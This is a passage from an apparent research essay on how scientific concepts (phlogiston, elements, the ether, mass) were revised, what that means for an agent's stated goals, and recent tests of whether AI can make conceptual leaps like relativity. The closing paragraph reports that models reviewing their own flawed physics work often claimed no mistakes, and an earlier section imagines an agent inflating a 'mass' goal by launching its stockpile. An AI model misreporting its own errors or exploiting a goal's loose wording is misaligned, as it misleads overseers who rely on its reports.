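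If an agent's goal had been to keep the air in a mine low in phlogiston, it could have continued after chemists abandoned phlogiston by keeping the air rich in oxygen. It is less clear whether an agent could have kept pursuing a goal of storing as much phlogiston as possible. Charcoal, metals and hydrogen all counted as rich in phlogiston, and they all combine readily with oxygen. A gram of hydrogen takes up 8 grams of oxygen, a gram of charcoal about 2.7 and a gram of iron about 0.4, so the agent could rank its stores by that measure. This ranking would suit an owner who wanted fuel, but not one who wanted phlogiston itself.

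### The chemical elements

Nineteenth-century chemists thought each element had its own atomic weight, and Dmitri Mendeleev ordered his periodic table mainly by weight. Ordering by weight alone put a few pairs of elements in the wrong order. Tellurium, for example, weighs more than iodine, but its reactions place it before iodine. Mendeleev suspected an error in the measured weight of tellurium. Measurement error was a reasonable first guess, as it was for the delivery robot's first ride in the lift.

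More measurements made that guess untenable. In 1913 Henry Moseley found that the square root of the frequency of an element's characteristic X-rays rises in nearly equal steps from one element to the next. His results put cobalt before nickel, although cobalt is slightly heavier. The steps followed the atomic number, which is the positive charge of the nucleus and is now known to be the number of protons. Around the same time, chemists found that lead from different radioactive ores had atomic weights from about 206 to nearly 208, yet no chemical reaction could separate the kinds. Frederick Soddy gave the name "isotopes" to atoms of the same element that differ in weight.

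The old vocabulary could express atomic number as a position in the periodic table, but not as a nuclear charge. It also couldn't describe isotopes, because a difference in atomic weight was supposed to mean a different element. Nor did equal weight guarantee the same element, since argon and calcium both have atoms with a weight of almost exactly 40. Some chemists, including Kasimir Fajans, wanted to count isotopes as separate elements. Friedrich Paneth argued that they should count as one element because they behave alike in chemical reactions, and chemists adopted atomic number as the definition of an element.

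Shared reference is a good reply to Kuhn here. A bottle of chlorine from 1850 is still a bottle of chlorine, and most of what chemists knew about its reactions is still true. Chemists changed the criterion for being an element but kept the same examples. The change in their beliefs was close to adding finer detail, since a chemist could have kept the old probabilities about chlorine as totals for its isotopes.

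But the idea of isotopes also changed the odds between older theories. In 1815 William Prout had proposed that the atoms of every element are built from hydrogen atoms, so their weights should be near whole numbers. Chlorine's weight of 35.45 seemed to refute him. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, cites Prout's theory as one that did badly in tests for most of the nineteenth century even though its basic entities exist. Once someone suggests that chlorine is a mixture, with about 76% of its atoms near a weight of 35 and 24% near 37, its average weight no longer counts strongly against Prout. The suggestion makes his theory more probable relative to its old rivals before anyone has weighed an isotope. Karni and Vierø's ratio rule would keep those odds fixed, so this case, like the surprise party, counts against applying the rule generally.

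A goal stated in terms of elements usually survives, but the best definition for chemistry can be wrong for a particular purpose. Suppose an agent has to fill an aquarium with water, defined as a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. Heavy water fits this definition because its hydrogen, an isotope with twice the usual weight, has the same atomic number as ordinary hydrogen. But animals can die when heavy water replaces too much of the ordinary water in their bodies. As with the carbon-14 diamond, the agent would need to know what the water was for.

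### The light ether

Augustin Fresnel treated light as a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid that filled all space. In the 1820s he derived equations for how much light a surface reflects, and physicists kept them unchanged after abandoning the ether.

A simple version of his reasoning covers light that strikes glass head-on. Light travels $n$ times more slowly in glass with refractive index $n$. Fresnel assumed that the ether is equally stiff in air and glass, which makes it $n^2$ times denser in the glass. Let the incoming wave have amplitude 1, the reflected wave $r$ and the transmitted wave $t$. The ether must not tear at the surface, so the displacements on the two sides match:

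$$1 + r = t.$$

The energy that leaves must also equal the energy that arrives. A wave's energy flow is proportional to density times speed times amplitude squared, which gives $1 - r^2 = n t^2$. Dividing this by the first equation gives

$$1 - r = n t.$$

Solving the two equations gives the reflected share of the energy as

$$r^2 = \left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^2,$$

which is $(0.5/2.5)^2$, or 4%, for glass with an index of 1.5.

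In James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, light consists of electric and magnetic fields, and $r$ and $t$ are amplitudes of the electric field. The electric field has to match across the surface, so $1 + r = t$, and the magnetic field has to match too, so $1 - r = nt$. These are the same equations as before, but they now describe fields.

For decades, the ether theory's failures were barely noticeable. If the ether was an elastic solid, it should also have carried compression waves, and nobody found any in light. But as Laudan recounts, experiment confirmed the theory's surprising prediction of a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow. Maxwell remarked that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

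Laudan uses the ether against the view that the success of mature sciences shows their theories to be approximately true. He argues that a theory cannot be approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing, and that many successful theories had central terms that, according to current science, refer to nothing. His twelve examples include phlogiston, the caloric theory of heat, the humours of ancient medicine and two ethers. He concludes that a theory's success is not good evidence that its entities exist. Defenders of the view can reply that sciences such as humoral medicine were not mature. Laudan answers that these defenders tend to define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which makes the claim true by definition.

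John Worrall's 1989 reply fits the ether case better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains that he wanted to take seriously the best argument on each side: the success of science would be a miracle if theories did not correspond to reality at all, yet scientists keep discarding entities they once believed in. Worrall pointed out that the structure expressed by Fresnel's equations survived in Maxwell's theory, along with the successful predictions, but Fresnel's full account of the mechanism did not. He held that this structure is the part of a theory to believe.

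The philosopher Stathis Psillos objects that unless the preserved structure represents something real, its survival could be just "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice" (quoted in Stemeroff, 2022). Physicists might keep old equations because they are convenient. Fresnel's equations are also unusual in having survived intact, since old equations more often survive only as approximations.

Worrall's view supports the idea behind de Blanc's map, which matches two models by their structure. The last years of the ether show a limit of both. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the earth's motion through the ether and did not find the effect they expected. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by supposing that moving objects shrink and moving clocks run slow. In its final form, his theory made the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity. No observation could change the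 odds between the two theories, so a Bayesian could only have chosen between them by their prior probabilities, for example by giving the simpler theory a higher one.

A goal of lighting a room would still have made sense after physicists abandoned the ether, but a goal of keeping an observatory at rest relative to the ether would not. Even within Lorentz's theory, no action or sensor could reveal whether the observatory was at rest, so the goal had the same problem as preferring a real diamond to a perfect copy.

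The ether helped physicists reach the theory that replaced it. Maxwell first described electric and magnetic fields as states of a mechanical ether and used that picture to find his equations. Physicists later dropped the ether and kept the fields. An agent might also be able to state a new concept in its old vocabulary and only later find that it doesn't need part of that vocabulary.

### Newtonian and relativistic mass

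In Newton's mechanics, an object's mass is its momentum divided by its velocity, and it does not depend on how fast the object moves. In relativity, no quantity has both properties. An object has a proper mass $m$, which is the same at every speed, and its momentum divided by its velocity is its relativistic mass:

$$M = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

where $v$ is the speed and $c$ the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, $M$ is 1.005 times $m$. At six tenths it is 1.25 times $m$.

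This failure was almost invisible in ordinary data. At the earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres per second, the two masses differ by only five parts in a billion. Around 1901, Walter Kaufmann's experiments showed that fast electrons were harder to deflect than they would be if their mass were constant. A learner with a good model of its measurement errors could have passed every check at everyday speeds without distinguishing the two masses.

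A Newtonian could have written the formula for $M$ but would have needed to specify what $v$ was relative to. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds also disagree about lengths, times and which events are simultaneous. Newton's absolute time cannot represent these disagreements.

Kuhn thought that the word "mass" had changed its referent. In a passage that *Meaning spaces* reproduces, he allows that people can measure the two masses in the same way at low speeds but adds that "even then they must not be conceived to be the same". Hartry Field offered a different account in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view that no fact settles whether a Newtonian's "mass" referred to relativistic mass or proper mass, so the word partially referred to both. Of the two, "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true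 only of relativistic mass, and "Mass does not change with speed" is true only of proper mass. On Field's account, a Newtonian's sentence is true if it is true under both readings and false if it is false under both. "A truck has more mass than the bicycle parked next to it" is true under both, so it is true.

Physicists have since mostly settled on one meaning of "mass". Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that relativistic mass had been falling out of use and that its critics use "mass" only for proper mass. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, discusses a letter in which Einstein called it improper to speak of the relativistic mass $M$ as the mass of a moving body. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that vague definitions of scientific terms usually do no harm because they normally still pick out one thing, and that scientists can tighten them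 when they don't.

Tightening the definition changes what an agent with a goal will do. Suppose its utility is the total mass of a stockpile. If mass means proper mass, the agent has to collect more material, but if it means relativistic mass, the agent can add 25% by sending the stockpile away at six tenths of the speed of light. Choosing proper mass still leaves some ambiguity. If two one-kilogram balls fly in opposite directions at that speed, their individual proper masses add up to 2 kilograms, but the proper mass of the pair together is 2.5 kilograms.

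Field's account suggests a cautious rule: the agent should count a plan as an improvement only if it is one under every reading of the goal. This rule would hardly restrict the agent at everyday speeds, and it would rule out launching the stockpile. But the agent can apply it only after it knows the readings. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field adds that future physicists may find distinctions that present ones miss, so today's terms may be indeterminate in ways nobody can yet detect. Steve Leeds replies that we can call earlier scientists' terms indeterminate but not our own, since "mass" in our own language refers to mass and nothing else. Even if Leeds is right about reference, programmers would still have to plan for the possibility that a term they use now will later be split.

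| Case | Did the failure show? | Could the old vocabulary state the new concept? | What became of the old term? | Which goals survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston | Yes, in weights, but chemists had ways to explain it | It could name the gas but misdescribed it | It dissolved, though some related terms had referred | Goals about good air or fuel |
| Element | Yes, but the first signs looked like measurement errors | Partly, as a position in the table | It kept its examples under a new definition | Most, unless isotopes matter |
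| Ether | Barely, for decades | Yes, as a state of the ether | It dissolved, but the equations stayed | Goals about light |
| Mass | Only at very high speeds | The formula, but not the new idea of time | It split in two | Most goals at everyday speeds |

Goals about effects that people could already check survived best. We would expect this from the natural latents theorem, at least where the old and new theories agree about those effects. For example, burning and the ability to turn a calx back into a metal were two separate signs of phlogiston, and both roughly indicate how readily a substance combines with oxygen.

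### Theories nobody had thought of

The four cases also bear on how much probability to reserve for unknown theories. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its competitors. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, calls this eliminative inference and quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem's worry about it: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

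Kyle Stanford turned this worry into an argument from history. Eliminating competitors is reliable only if the true theory is among those scientists consider. In the past, scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported about equally well and that later scientists accepted. According to *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023), Stanford thinks present scientists are very unlikely to have succeeded where their predecessors failed, so there are probably good alternatives that nobody has yet conceived.

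Buonocore and colleagues report Juha Saatsi's criticism that Stanford's argument is less new than it looks compared with older arguments from the failure of past theories. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends it against a related charge, arguing that it goes deeper because it helps explain why science falls short when it does. Laudan listed successful theories that turned out to be false, and Stanford argues that such failures happened because nobody had thought of the better theory.

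Only that cause matters for a learner with a limited hypothesis space, and it is why the catch-all should get a fairly high prior. The argument is strongest in fundamental science and much weaker for a delivery robot on its usual rounds, because people have already worked out most of the concepts the robot needs.

Stanford (2003) is also sceptical of attempts to save realism by believing only the parts of a theory that will last, and calls the results "Pyrrhic victories". The difficulty is that people usually identify those parts only after the theory has been replaced. Fresnel's equations now look like the part worth keeping, but Maxwell, who knew them well, had great confidence in the ether. An agent deciding which of its concepts to attach a goal to would have to choose before it knew which ones would last.

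### Measuring a revolution in text

In *Geometric Signatures of Conceptual Reorganization*, Ntounis, Schwartzman and colleagues (2026) looked for conceptual change in the scientific literature. They studied special relativity, Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the Higgs mechanism in particle physics, deep learning, and the attention mechanism that modern language models use. An embedding model turned each paper into a list of numbers, with similar papers getting similar lists. For each case, the researchers described the new concept and nine neighbouring ones, and assigned a paper to a concept only if the match was clear.

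They then removed all the papers on one concept and measured how far this changed the arrangement of the concepts in each year. One measure was the concepts' overall spread and the other was the average distance between them. If a concept reorganised its field, removing it should have a different effect after it emerged than before. The study's score for this is

$$D = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{after}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{before}}}{s},$$

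where each $\bar\Delta$ is the average yearly change from removing the papers and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the yearly changes.

For special relativity, the larger of the two scores was 7.61, six times that of the next concept. In 5,000 trials, neither removing random papers of similar dates nor shuffling the concept labels produced a result this extreme. The result remained significant after the researchers corrected for searching 110 combinations of concept and year (p = 0.0008).

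The other cases are less convincing. The new concept ranked first in three of them and fourth for attention, and all four passed the tests with random papers and shuffled labels. But after the allowance for searching, the p-values were 0.15 for Gödel, 0.088 for deep learning and 0.97 for attention. The Higgs mechanism had the highest score, 14.57, but this was an artefact of one misassigned 1956 paper about cosmic time. That paper alone represented the concept in all four years before the supposed change, so the yearly figures barely varied, $s$ was close to zero and $D$ became very large. Without it, the score fell to 1.24 and the concept dropped to eighth place.

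Even the result for relativity rests on few papers. Only 62 of 2,314 met the strict criteria for any concept, 16 of them for relativity, and four of the ten concepts had none. Removing a single paper, Emil Cohn's 1904 work on an alternative theory of moving bodies, cut the score to 2.43. Cohn's paper probably explains why the study dates the change to 1902, three years before Einstein's first paper on relativity, since each year's figure includes papers from up to two years before and after. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other embedding models, relativity ranked first with four of the five models and ninth with the other.

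Einstein's 1905 paper is in the collection, but the method did not assign it to relativity. Ntounis and colleagues explain that they measure when a community starts to organise its work around a concept, not when someone invents it. A theory that later proved false could produce the same signal. The method might help historians date a change, but an agent cannot use it to notice a gap in its own ontology, because the signal appears only after people have adopted the new concept.

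### Hindsight, selection and communities

Hindsight makes the failures of old theories look clearer than they were. Astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and in 1846 they discovered Neptune, whose gravity was responsible. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and general relativity finally explained the orbit in 1915. The two problems looked much alike at the time, but only Mercury's required a new theory of gravity rather than another planet.

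Hindsight also affects the tools, because the embedding models Ntounis and colleagues used were trained on text written long after relativity became standard physics. The researchers suggest using models trained only on earlier literature. Training language models this way would also let researchers test whether an AI could rediscover relativity without having read about it.

The four cases were chosen because the old ontology failed, and all of them ended with a theory that worked better. Historians write less about new concepts that scientists proposed and then dropped, such as Vulcan, or about the years spent looking for them. Laudan's list is not a random sample of past theories either. The four cases can show how a change happened, but not how often a surprising result calls for a new concept.

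Finally, communities of scientists made these changes, and a community can try several ontologies at once. Priestley defended phlogiston until he died in 1804, long after most chemists had accepted oxygen. Kuhn argued that scientists can reasonably disagree about a new theory because they give different weight to values such as simplicity and accuracy. A single agent would have to keep track of the rival theories itself and still choose one action. Chemists also had little reason to want phlogiston for its own sake, so they could give it up without losing a goal. The goals in these four cases had to be invented.

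## Testing whether AI can make the conceptual shift of a scientific revolution

To learn whether an AI could have discovered relativity, researchers have to keep later accounts of the theory out of its training data. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Several groups have since tried related experiments. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a feature in Nature, concludes that AI is still a long way from a breakthrough like Einstein's.

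### The Einstein test

The most detailed protocol for such an "Einstein test" dates from May 2026. Developers first submit their system and its training procedure to a testing team. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it. The system may learn only from this material. The testers describe the problem scientists faced at the time, without hinting at which facts later turned out to matter. The system can ask for the results of any experiment that was possible in that period, and can propose its own if the one it wants was not possible. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

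The training cutoff determines which step the test measures. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and, by 1907, the idea behind general relativity, that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. The training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff could include both, so the model would only have to finish a theory whose central idea was already in print. That would still be a great achievement, but a test of the original idea needs an earlier cutoff. It also needs German training text, since Einstein published these papers in German and the historical models below were trained mainly on English text.

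### What the historical models have done

A historical language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one with about 3.3 billion parameters on text from before 1900. He described physical effects to it, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. According to 张, the model once suggested that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in separate packets. But it did not develop the idea. It mostly failed, producing physics that sounded plausible but did not connect the effects to one another.

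Even this near miss is hard to interpret. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, the kind of hint the protocol forbids. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, which it calls GPT-1900, learned to follow instructions from answers written by a modern language model. Those answers could have introduced later ideas.

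Luo and colleagues trained their own model, TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Almost all of its text comes from books in Harvard's library, and scientific papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13%. The largest of these models is Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's theory of computation, but they report a test of programming instead. After seeing a few examples of Python code, Talkie could write some very short programs. In one case it changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

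All three models are weak by current standards. On multiple-choice questions from school science, where guessing gets about 25% right, Luo and colleagues found that Hla's model scored 37%, TypewriterLM 43% and Talkie 56%. GPT-2 XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model from 2019, scored 51%. Models that get so many of these questions wrong are unlikely to discover relativity, even if a better model could.

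*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) tested an older revolution, the shift from Earth-centred to Sun-centred astronomy. De Bernardis trained a small model (110 million parameters) on general books with astronomy filtered out, and then on geocentric texts such as Ptolemy's *Almagest*. The model completed sentences about the heavens 1,680 times, and 5.7% of the completions mentioned the Earth moving. One stated that the Earth turns on its axis, in the middle of a confused passage about Saturn and Jupiter. About 94% of the output was only partly coherent.

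The model had mentioned a moving Earth more often, in 8.3% of completions, before it was trained on the geocentric texts. This suggests that the phrases did not come from reasoning about astronomy. The general books included fairly recent ones, so some later knowledge may have passed the filter. The geocentric texts may also be a source, since Aristotle and Ptolemy both discuss a moving Earth in order to reject it. De Bernardis says that the results neither show that a model can reason its way to a Sun-centred theory nor rule it out.

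### How later knowledge leaks in

A historical model can look more original than it is if later knowledge leaks into its training data. An old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes, and a library may file every issue of a journal under the year the journal began. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a filing error of this kind. Leakage also gave Talkie information about who was president in 1936 and some details of the Second World War. Modern text-recognition software can also insert modern facts into the old pages it transcribes. Levine and colleagues therefore used older software, but it makes many errors. Training on its raw output is only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raises this to about 70%.

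Researchers measure leakage in two main ways. One is to give the model short descriptions of events and compute its surprise in bits per byte of text:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length in bytes}}.$$

If a model's training data excludes text written after the cutoff, its surprise should rise for events after that date. This happens with the historical models, while a modern model's surprise stays fairly flat. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model trained on classical Chinese, shows that such a rise is weak evidence that later text was excluded. Surprise also rose for the later years in a model whose training collection contained the test history itself. Old-fashioned training text can apparently produce the rise without any cutoff.

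The other way is to ask the model about each event. Luo and colleagues found that Talkie's answers showed some knowledge of 53% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it, about nine of 1,025. For Hla's model, the figures were 13.5% and 0.2%. A low figure for later events is weak evidence that the training data excluded them when the model also recalls few earlier events, because it may have been trained on later events that it can't recall. For an Einstein test, a stray footnote about relativity in the training data would also matter far more than the name of a later president, and questions about events would not reveal it.

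Telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date would be much easier, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. Further training doesn't reliably remove it either. When De Bernardis trained a modern model with 7 billion parameters on his geocentric texts, the share of its answers that favoured a Sun-centred astronomy fell from 21% to 3%, but the main change was in its writing style. It used premodern explanations about twice as often, but when it did, it was no more likely than before to put the Earth at the centre. One answer, written in antique prose, explained the Sun's yearly path by the Earth's motion.

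### Hiding the names

Researchers can also disguise a historical episode instead of removing it from the training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a language model with 20 billion parameters pairs of competing explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the existing description. Three pairs came from the history of science, such as relativity and Lorentz's ether, and two were constructed as controls. The model saw each pair 12 times with the original names, 12 times with every name replaced but statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data, and 12 times with neither names nor statistics.

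| Episode | Names shown | Names hidden, statistics shown | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Excluding relativity, the model chose correctly in only 17 of the 48 trials (35%) that hid the names but showed the statistics, whereas guessing would get 50%. Relativity stayed recognisable because its formulas contain $1/\sqrt{1-v^2}$, with speeds measured as fractions of the speed of light. Renaming $v$ doesn't change the expression's shape, and few other theories contain it.

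*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* concludes that on these five episodes the model behaved as though it were recalling the answer instead of judging. I think recall can explain only part of the result. Nobody has written histories of the two constructed pairs, yet the model's accuracy on them fell from 83% to 25% when the names were removed. Meaningful names may make a description easier to follow, and changing names affects language models' scores even in school arithmetic. Five episodes are also very few, since 12 answers to the same question are not 12 independent tests. The experiment still shows that a model's success on a famous episode is poor evidence that it could have made the discovery.

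### Good predictions without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits, as Johannes Kepler could, has also learned something like Isaac Newton's law of gravity. To avoid the problem of historical text, they trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next positions of simulated planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems it had not seen.

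The researchers then trained the network further on a small number of examples that gave the force on a planet at points along its orbit. If the network had already organised what it had learned around forces, this task should have been easy to learn, but its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for formulas that described these predictions, they found a different law for each sample of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's.

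The force task is one case of a more general test that fits a network to many small datasets and examines what it predicts for inputs outside them. The network should give matching answers for situations that the true world model treats as the same state, and should usually give different answers for different states. In the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that networks tended to treat positions with the same legal next moves as alike, even when the pieces on the board differed. The networks' training had only required them to predict legal moves, so it did little to make them learn the distinctions a player would need.

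A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), found that transformers can learn the Newtonian model if their designers build in a few simple assumptions, such as that nearby points in space should have similar representations. How far back the network can look also matters. With a long stretch of the orbit in view, it learned a Keplerian model based on the shape of the whole path. With only a short stretch, it learned one based on forces. A standard approximation suggests why:

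$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a(x_t)\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

Here $x_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, and $a$ is the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass. The two latest positions show where the planet would go if nothing pulled on it, so a network that is given little else has to learn the acceleration. A network that is given much more of the orbit can fit an ellipse without the concept of force.

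The original failure was therefore not inherent in transformers. But the researchers already knew Newton's law, so they could tell when they had found the right assumptions. A system facing an unknown law would have to choose between the Keplerian and Newtonian models without that knowledge, and both may predict well on the original task. A wider range of tasks would help it choose, because Newton's model, unlike Kepler's, also applies to falling objects and tides.

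### Whether language models can leap to new premises

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that making language models larger would not be enough. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case to predict a result, and induction infers a rule from many cases and results. Abduction starts with a surprising result and infers a case, or a new rule, that would explain it. Scientists tried to explain Mercury's orbit in both ways, first with a new case, the hypothetical planet Vulcan, and later with a new rule, general relativity. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but calls them "structurally incapable" of the leap to new premises.

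Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because there was too little data. Newton's theory had only one known failure, a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. 冷眸 (2026), in *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*, a summary and translation of Zahavy's paper, explains that training improves a learner by reducing its errors, and Newton's theory left almost no error to reduce.

This is a good argument against a learner that only tries to predict better, but physicists also had evidence that did not appear as prediction errors. By Zahavy's own account, experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to acceleration equals its response to gravity. Newton's theory allows the two to differ and gives no reason why they don't. In his theory, gravity also acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity. A learner that prefers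 simple and consistent theories could respond to both problems without any new data. Zahavy writes that Einstein was dissatisfied because physics described matter and fields so differently.

Zahavy's claim that language models lack abduction is too strong as stated. In OPINE-World and HUME, language models propose hidden properties to explain surprising results, which fits his definition. A model did less well in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, where it had to suggest terms missing from a formula and the missing part was $0.4\sin 3x$. In each run, between two and five of its eight suggestions improved the formula enough to pass a test, but it never suggested $\sin 3x$. These are all small steps, so Zahavy could fairly say that none of them replaces a basic premise. His argument would then be about how large a conceptual change a model can make, which is harder to settle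 by looking at the model's structure.

As a remedy, Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated physical experience, because Einstein imagined what a person in an accelerating lift would feel. I doubt that this would supply the missing premise, which is that nobody inside a lift could tell whether it was accelerating or at rest on Earth. In a simulator that follows nineteenth-century physics, where gravity has no effect on light, a beam would appear to curve across the accelerating lift but go straight across the one at rest. Einstein's premise implies that the beam curves in both, so the simulator would count as evidence against him. A simulator that got this right would need general relativity, or at least its central premise, built in.

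### Did the mathematical results of 2026 need new concepts?

In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when you place a given number of points on a plane. He conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, and the AI showed that it can grow faster than that.

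Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers on the orbit study, calls this a real conceptual advance. 张 reports that he thinks the AI did not succeed by brute force, because it introduced some small new abstractions. He adds that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and that this differs from Einstein's kind of discovery. Such abstractions meet Cao and Yang's search-budget condition for a useful new concept if the AI could not have found the answer without them.

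The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can invent concepts while answering a question. It is weaker evidence that AI can make the conceptual shift of a scientific revolution, because the question and the rules for answering it stayed the same. "Point" and "distance" still mean what they meant in 1946, and anyone with enough training can check the proof. Einstein, by contrast, had to give up absolute time, which other physicists used to judge whether an answer made sense.

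The gap between proving theorems and extending an ontology may be smaller than this suggests. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examined eight concepts in modern particle physics and found that four came from mathematical arguments before any experiment. For example, one particle seemed to consist of three identical quarks in the same state, which quantum theory forbids. Physicists proposed that quarks have a further property, now called colour, so that the three could differ. An AI good at finding contradictions and proving what would remove them might reach concepts of this kind. It would still need experiments to determine which possible solution is correct.

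### Larger models and invented worlds

The failures of historical models are very weak evidence about the abilities of current leading models, which are trained with far more computation. Training Talkie on its 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 15 times as many. Levine and colleagues planned to release a historical model at GPT-3's level in the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* still listed Talkie among the largest historical models.

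The amount of old text available also limits how capable the model can be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A cutoff of 1900 would leave less text. Developers might make the model more capable by adding training in mathematics or in simulated environments that reveal no later physics, but they would have to take care that the exercises did not favour the answer they hoped for.

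Another approach is to test leading models on laws that nobody has written about. ARIA (2026) built a simple AI scientist called Albert, which uses virtual instruments to explore environments with laws unlike those of our universe. This keeps the answer out of the training data and works with a model of any size. However, the designers have to invent the laws, and understanding a world that people can design in a few weeks may require a much smaller conceptual change than relativity did.

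Recent models have struggled even in such worlds. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out and apply unfamiliar physics. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. The models passed 6 of 15 trials there, 6 of 15 with Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in an invented world with new laws in four areas of physics. In that last world they almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but often got the amount wrong because they slipped back into ordinary physics. In at least two thirds of the trials that contained an earlier mistake, the model's review of its own work reported none. Stronger models have come out since, but a system that returns to its old ontology without noticing would need someone else to check its work.
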